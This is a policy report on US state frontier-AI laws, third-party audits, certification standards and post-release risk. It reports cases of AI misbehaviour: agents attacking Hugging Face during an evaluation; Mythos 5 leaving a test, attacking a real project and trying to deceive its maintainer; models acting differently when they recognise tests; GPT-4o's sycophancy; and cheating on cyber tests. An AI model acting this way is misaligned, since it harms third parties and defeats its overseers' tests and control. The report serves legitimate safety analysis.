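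Publication puts some pressure on developers to keep their frameworks strong. Customers, journalists and rivals can compare frameworks, and a company that weakens its own has to explain why in public. Most of the largest developers have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so they would gain little from writing a much vaguer framework for California than the one they must already give the AI Office. The state laws are weakest for a developer that has not signed the Code and cares little about its reputation for safety.

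### The Illinois audits

Illinois requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first such mandate in the United States. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

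The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations with the reasons for them
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
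- the methods of the audit, the people who carried it out and any conflicts of interest

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the state. If officials ask to see the report, the developer can still make the redactions the act permits. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. However, the act creates no procedure for obtaining them.

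Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This is a real improvement on California's law, which does not require anyone outside the company to check. An auditor could catch a developer that promised a test and skipped it. However, the auditor examines compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, and does not have to test the model or judge whether the framework's thresholds are safe. The mandatory audit also does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

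Auditors may also have an incentive to be lenient. Illinois prevents a developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but the developer can still hire a more lenient firm the following year. Licensing and rotation rules did not keep pollution auditors honest in Gujarat, and Illinois has neither. It also lacks the random assignment and independent rechecks that researchers introduced in Gujarat. Publishing the reports may help, since the auditor's name will be on any report that misses an obvious failure.

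### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing, according to CIO Dive. The bills develop the auditing profession but do not yet require anyone to use it. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains how they fit together. SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess whether a developer controls its risks adequately. An earlier version would have created a dedicated commission instead, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Registration becomes mandatory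 on 1 January 2029, as de Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

Neither California's law nor New York's requires a developer to hire an auditor. Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors, and its first audits are due a year before California's register becomes compulsory. If California's standards are good, Illinois auditors could adopt them voluntarily. Virginia may pass its own licensing law, since its legislature has asked a state commission to recommend one.

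### Enforcement so far

Of the three frontier laws, only California's SB 53 is in force. Its most important test so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Inadequate safeguards do not in themselves breach SB 53. The state could rely on the law only if OpenAI had broken its own framework, made a prohibited false statement, or failed to publish or report something the law required.

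OpenAI may not have been required to report the attack. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows about models escaping control came from companies' voluntary reports. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of incidents. The summary will be anonymised, so readers may learn how many reports arrived but not which companies sent them.

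The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same developer up to $600 million. A month's head start over competitors could easily be worth more than the state fine, even if the company were certain to be caught. Several violations would multiply the penalty, but it is unclear how courts will count them. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more than the fine, especially if it sells to banks and hospitals.

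### "Trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 see its main purpose as producing evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use what everyone has learned to write later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the three laws.

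The argument for trusting companies at this stage is reasonable, because a legislature that had fixed a list of tests in 2024 would have missed much of what models can do now. Mandatory disclosure also prevents a company from gaining an advantage over a more careful rival by publishing nothing.

The argument that California verifies what companies disclose is weaker. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services documents to read but no power to inspect a company, test a model or order a change. The attorney general can gather evidence in a lawsuit but needs some reason to bring one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California should build on the law. They want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Few people have the relevant expertise, as the writers'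 own careers illustrate. Since working on their report, one has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

The three existing statutes share their definitions and most of their wording, so critics who worry about a patchwork of state laws have a weak case against them. A developer can write one framework, in the detail that New York requires, and publish it for all three states. It must handle registrations, fees and incident reports separately, but these are minor costs for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The critics' case becomes stronger as states start to require different kinds of outside checks.

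### Bills that would go further

Massachusetts could soon require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate has passed a provision to do so, Mendelsohn (2026) writes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Large developers would have to hire the evaluators for an assessment every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The evaluators would have to examine the model itself, whereas an Illinois auditor could approve a company that faithfully followed a poor framework. The developer would still choose the evaluator.

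Anthropic and other large companies disagree about the proposal. OpenAI has warned that it would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The proposal may fail for procedural reasons anyway. It is Section 164 of an economic development bill, but the House version, which passed by 148 votes to 2, has no rules on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass an agreed text by the end of the session on 5 January 2027. In early December, a House negotiator said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation.

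In California, Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, on 7 December 2026. The bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, so companies would no longer choose their own, as in the Gujarat experiment with factories. Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to obtain information about one. The bill would define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so start-ups that spend that much would no longer escape the main duties because their revenue is low.

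*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary, notes that the bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, provided that legislators fix some technical problems, and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. California's attorney general is co-sponsoring the bill, and some OpenAI employees have spoken in favour of it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that a draft federal law could conflict with some of California's new proposals if Congress adopted it as written.

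## Is there a standard a model can be certified against?

The Massachusetts and California bills would change who tests a model, but to certify it, any evaluator would still need a quantity to measure, a method that gives the same result whoever uses it, and a pass mark.

The American limit on lead in toys has all three. Since 2009, the paint on a children's product may contain at most 90 parts of lead per million by weight. A technician scrapes off the paint, dissolves it in hot acid and measures the lead with a spectrometer. A second laboratory should get nearly the same figure from the same toy. The toy passes if the figure is 90 or lower, and the laboratory doesn't have to decide how much lead a child can tolerate because Congress has already set the limit.

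### A threshold for biological weapons

Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 system card, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes this threshold as the functional replacement of rare expert talent, which the company considers the limiting factor in developing them.

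| | Lead in toy paint | CB-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Lead as a share of the paint's weight | Help to a novice, with no agreed unit |
| Method | A published laboratory procedure | Tests that the developer selects |
| Pass mark | 90 parts per million | "Significantly" |

The easiest gap to fill is which quantity to measure. Researchers already talk about uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with the model than without it. If 5% of novices succeed using only the internet and 10% succeed using both the internet and a model, the uplift is a factor of two.

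A pass mark is harder to set, because the same relative uplift can be trivial or disastrous. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack. If a model doubles each person's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.001 to 0.002. If it doubles the chance from 5% to 10%, the number rises from 50 to 100. A regulator would need to estimate how many people will try and how often they would succeed without the model, and nobody knows either number well.

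No ethical experiment can ask people to build a weapon, so researchers have to use a harmless task that requires similar skills.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, held in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

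These tasks had proper pass marks. To pass the cell-culture task, for instance, a participant had to grow three successive batches of cells, with at least 70% of the first batch and 85% of the other two alive. An automated counter measured the percentage alive, and the staff assessing the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In cell culture alone, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, which was just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

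That range includes both a slight hindrance and a large amount of help, because so few people finished. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to complete the central tasks. With the rate they actually saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A common formula for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, is

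*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each of two groups, or 640 in total. This is four times the size of a trial that took eight weeks of laboratory time.

The results also went out of date quickly, because the participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, which developers had replaced by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants didn't have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project, and people who are better at using AI might get more out of it.

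### How developers decide without a trial

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. In June it had also placed Mythos 5 below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It then placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, found that most of the case for placing Mythos 5.1 there came from red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. In these tests the model did not show strategic judgement or offer expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice.

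Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The company's *System Card* (2026) reports that the two models differed only modestly across the tests and that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

All this is reasonable evidence, and far cheaper than a trial. But another team of experts might judge the same answers differently, which makes red-teaming much less repeatable than dissolving paint in acid. Comparison also carries errors forward, so if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too. A series of models, each only modestly better than the last, could cross the threshold without any single comparison revealing it.

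The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's framework. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic has also added safeguards against novel weapons to models it judged below CB-2. This is prudent, but it means that even Anthropic doesn't treat the threshold as a pass mark. The post proposes adding warning levels below the threshold, based on which obstacles to weapon-making a model can remove.

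### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It matters for certification if the model then behaves differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Volkswagen programmed its cars to do this, but a model can learn to do it in training without anyone intending it.

Researchers can test whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour by editing the reasoning it writes before it acts. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such an experiment. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed passages in which it recognised a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. The effect was partial, and the researchers were not sure why.

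The problem of models recognising tests seems to be growing. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found this in 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous. Without those estimates, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

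### Replaying the July incident

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations.

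In October the institute published two sets of experiments based on the incident, both run in offline simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) first replayed the moment just before the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue.

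Mythos 5 continued attacking or preparing to attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. But when they asked it about the situation separately, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although for some the gap depended on the question's wording. A certifier who interviewed these models would therefore have learned little about how they act.

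The second set used 100 simulated hacking exercises, with 200 to 500 runs per model. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the simulator was making up the results of its actions.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Runs stating that results were made up |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
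| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 look much safer, but they also mentioned far more often, without being asked, that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned this in 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

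GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high, since a model may behave worse than it would in real use if it treats its targets as fake. It may also behave better if it treats the situation as a check on its conduct, so the figures for the newer Claude models could be too low.

Both models scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if attacking were easier.

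This test has a quantity to measure, a method and an obvious pass mark of zero, and both models would pass. But a certificate is useful only if the test result predicts what happens outside the test. Toy regulators don't have this problem, because paint contains the same amount of lead in a child's bedroom as in the lab.

Even if a model behaved identically in tests and in use, seeing no attacks in tests would not prove that it never attacks. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. For the 300 runs of Opus 5.5, that limit is 1%, but the real limit is higher because the runs repeated the same 100 exercises and so were not fully independent. At a rate of 1%, a million similar tasks would produce about 10,000 attempted attacks.

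### Where formal standards stand

No standards body has published pass/fail criteria for the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, but the request concerned high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. General-purpose models still have no harmonised standard. European standards take six years on average to develop, so one begun now would arrive in 2032. The Commission's planned reforms might bring that forward to 2030.

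The international bodies ISO and IEC publish AI standards, but the best known, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI and sets no limits on what a model may do. Government testing institutes are still comparing methods. Their international network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice, according to UK AISI.

The United States has gone furthest towards an official test, but President Trump's June order classifies the test's cyber benchmarks. That rules out self-certification, because a developer can't declare that its model meets a limit it isn't allowed to see. Only the government can run the test, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

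Any published capability test would need to be replaced often. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR concluded that the tasks could not show the upper limit of the model's abilities. Failing a test can show that a model lacks an ability, at least if the testers tried hard enough to bring it out, but once models pass, the test can no longer show that they are below any higher threshold. A few months later, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.2 mainly from one task and from what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview.

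Results also depend on how much computing power the testers let a model use. UK AISI found that raising the usual cap changed both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast the most advanced models appeared to improve. A standard could fix the cap to make tests repeatable, but the tests would then underestimate what a model can do for a user who gives it more computing power. The institute also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so a high score does not always show the skill the test is meant to measure.

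### Certifying the process

One response is to certify how a company manages risk rather than how its models behave, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. An accredited auditor checks that the company has named who is responsible, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. Two auditors should usually agree on whether a company has done these things, and the certificate doesn't expire when a new model comes out.

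The certificate can establish that a company has a system and follows it, but not that its tests measure the right thing or that the model is safe. It would catch a developer that skips its own tests under commercial pressure. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but it contained no prediction of how Mythos 5 would behave 18 months later. The breast-implant maker PIP also had an acceptable quality system on paper.

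Process standards could still do more than they do now if they set rules for testing. A standard could require a minimum number of runs, a minimum computing budget, some tests with safeguards off, and a published estimate of how often the model recognised that it was being tested and how much that changed the results. An auditor could check whether a developer had met each requirement. Such rules would make two developers' results comparable, which is probably necessary before anyone can agree on a pass mark, though they would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

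### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For example, to argue that a model won't help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer might claim that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. If the model has that knowledge, the developer could claim that the safeguards block dangerous requests and that nobody can steal the weights and remove those safeguards. UK AISI has published a template for arguing that a model lacks an ability, using cyberattacks as the example, and a sample safety case for safeguards against misuse.

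Anthropic's August risk report resembles a safety case. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

A safety case suits a technology without agreed limits. Developers can use new kinds of evidence as models change, and critics can see which claim they disagree with. The EU's Code of Practice requires Model Reports, which have some of the same advantages. But a safety case depends on its evidence, and a model that behaves well because it recognises tests would mislead both the developer and the reviewer. The format also has no pass mark, so competent reviewers can read the same argument and disagree about whether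 the remaining risk is acceptable.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, largely because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe.

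Safety cases have a better reputation in Britain's offshore oil industry, which had to adopt them after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator there may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Anthropic did not need anyone to accept its risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, had the power to request an outside review but had not done so.

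## How can a model's risks change after release?

Test results and safety cases describe a model at one moment and in one setup, but its risks can change within weeks of release, even if its weights stay the same. The provider may update the model, and other people may alter it or build software around it. Users may learn to get more out of the same model or find ways past its safeguards. Circumstances can also change, for instance when millions more people start using the model or when the people it could harm improve their defences.

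### The provider changes the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight without renaming it, and users often can't tell. The company can retrain the weights, rewrite the system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation), adjust the filters that block dangerous requests, or connect the model to new tools.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how one such update went wrong. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year, all under the same name. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out a noticeably more sycophantic version, which flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

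The cause was how answers were scored in training. The model writes answers, and the company adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

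OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, so the company released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

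Sycophancy is much less serious than the catastrophic risks covered by the American state laws, but a more dangerous change could reach users in the same way. It is reassuring that the developer could fix the model for every user within a day, since few carmakers could repair every car they had sold that quickly.

### Other people change it

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the ways of customising a model by how deeply they change it. The shallowest are writing careful prompts, adjusting settings and giving the model documents to consult. Fine-tuning goes deeper because it changes the weights. The deepest is distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. They regard a customised model's output as the joint product of the provider and the customer, and suggest keeping the original version. If the customised model gives a harmful answer,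 investigators can then give the original the same request to see whether the answer came from the provider's model or the customer's changes.

Customers can also write agent software, a program that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work over many steps. This can greatly change a model's performance without changing its weights. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three kinds of agent software on the same set of general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the choice of software changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 6. The Claude figure excludes attempts affected by a technical fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points.

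Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the software, but Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder tasks. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found the opposite pattern with software that other AI models wrote. This software raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.488 to 0.750, but raised the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash's score only from 0.761 to 0.871, and Gemini got worse at some tasks it already handled well. A certifier can't assume, then, that these gains will shrink or grow as models improve.

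A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off customers. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download the model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such altered models on the sharing platform Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average. About 89 new altered models appeared each month until November 2025. The rate then rose to about 338, after someone released a tool that reduced the alteration to a single command.

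Many of these models are too weak to be a serious threat. About 41% of the altered versions and copies have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough for a home computer. But the best open-weight models are much more capable. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

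### Testing the altered version first

A developer can try these alterations itself before publishing the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The researchers simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

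The altered versions still performed worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, they were at best marginally better than open-weight models that anyone could already download. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Modifying an open-weight model as an attacker would is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of open weights should include the ways an attacker could feasibly modify them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning. But OpenAI could only try the methods it had in 2025, and someone can now apply newer training data or agent software to the same weights.

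### How much training is an improvement worth?

It is hard to compare a better score in biology with a better score in programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed expressing both as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with compute *C* reaches a higher score once it has a new tool. If a model without the tool would need training compute *C*′ to reach that score, then

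compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Davidson and colleagues give an example involving mathematical word problems. A model with 6 billion weights generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it, the checker, picked the most promising one. This combination beat a model with 175 billion weights that answered without a checker. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model had taken 26 times as much compute to train, so the checker improved results more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the checker used about 0.05% of the compute that had gone into the original model, but answering each question then took roughly 200 times as much compute as before.

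Most of the improvements the researchers surveyed helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These figures are rough because the researchers ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies to a particular benchmark. For example, access to a calculator may be worth a lot of extra training on an arithmetic benchmark but make no difference on a chemistry one.

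In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the method to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Its central estimate was a gain of about 10, within a range from 1 to 100. Extra training and longer thinking contributed about equally, and because gains multiply, each accounted for a factor of roughly 3. Longer thinking doesn't change the model's weights, so on these estimates a user could get a roughly threefold gain by letting the model think for longer. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which models shared the same base.

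A tenfold gain would make the model in the earlier example, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, perform on some tasks like one above the American states' training-compute threshold. The model would still fall below the threshold, because computation used to run it does not count towards the legal total.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that legislators take into account the computation a model uses to answer questions. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more of it usually reduces the training computation needed by a factor of about 100. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, however, that a revised threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The developer can't know on release day how people will use it.

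### People get more from the same model

The simplest way to get more from a model is to let it work for longer. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how hacking ability changes when testers raise the usual cap on tokens per task. It measured ability as a time horizon, which here means how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar result for GPT-5.3 Codex, whose horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its cap was raised from 2 million to 10 million tokens.

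Attackers can afford such budgets. In UK AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The effect of extra computation varies widely between kinds of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the cap from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 12 percentage points on average. The gain was 15 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, but only 8 when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. Scores on a set of medical questions also hardly changed.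 Extra computation seems to help most when a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking, where an attacker can see whether the attack worked.

People also discover existing weaknesses in a model's safeguards after release. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. Once somebody publishes one, thousands of people can copy it without any skill. The two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 existed before the agency found them, but the practical risk depended on who knew about them.

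RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* illustrates how quickly these changes can add up. In its research, novices with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 found the harder hacking challenges very difficult, but people with no security expertise can now solve all of them using AI agents. The models have also improved since then, so only part of the change comes from people using them better.

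### The surroundings change

Rare failures become regular events as a model gains users. If something goes badly wrong for one user in ten million each week, a trial with a few thousand people will almost certainly miss it. With 500 million users, it will happen about 50 times a week.

Developers also tend to test one copy of a model at a time, but customers run many together. The copies can share what they learn and divide up the work, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. They can also fail on the same tasks. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) gave 55 programming tasks to 30 agents built on two Claude models. The average agent failed 36% of the tasks. If the failures had been independent and equally likely on every task, at least half of the agents would have failed on fewer than one task in ten. Instead, at least half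 failed on 23 of the 55 tasks, or 42%. A company that uses copies of a model to check one another's work may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

The same model is also more dangerous to some targets than to others. UK AISI ran autonomous agents against a test copy of its own computer systems. Every model it tried found flaws worth patching, and one basic commercial alarm system did not flag any of the agents' activity. An organisation that relies on such an alarm is at greater risk from these models than one that has run the same kind of test and fixed the flaws it found.

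### One model, twelve months apart

Suppose a developer tests how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks and signs a declaration based on the results. The developer's safety framework allows a success rate of up to 20%. A year later, the weights have not changed. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Release day | Twelve months later | Does the declaration still cover it? |
|---|---|---|
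| The weights are the ones tested | The same weights | Yes |
| 1% of requests for help with an attack get past the filters | 2%, because the developer loosened the filters after complaints | No |
| 10% of attacks on a vulnerable target succeed, using the tested agent software and 2 million tokens | Still 10% in that setup, but 25% with newer software and 20 million tokens | Only in the original setup |
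| 10 million weekly users | 30 million | No |
| 80% of targets are vulnerable | 40%, after a year of patching | No, but this change lowers the risk |

If one weekly user in 100,000 asks for help with an attack, the expected number of successful attacks per week on release day is

10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

and a year later it is

30,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.6

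That is an increase from about 4 successful attacks a year to about 31. No single change was large, but together they multiplied the risk by 7.5. Without the patching, the increase would have been 15-fold.

The success rate causes the most difficulty for a certifier. A regulator that repeated the original test would get 10% again and conclude that the model still complied, even though the success rate with the newer software was well above the 20% limit.

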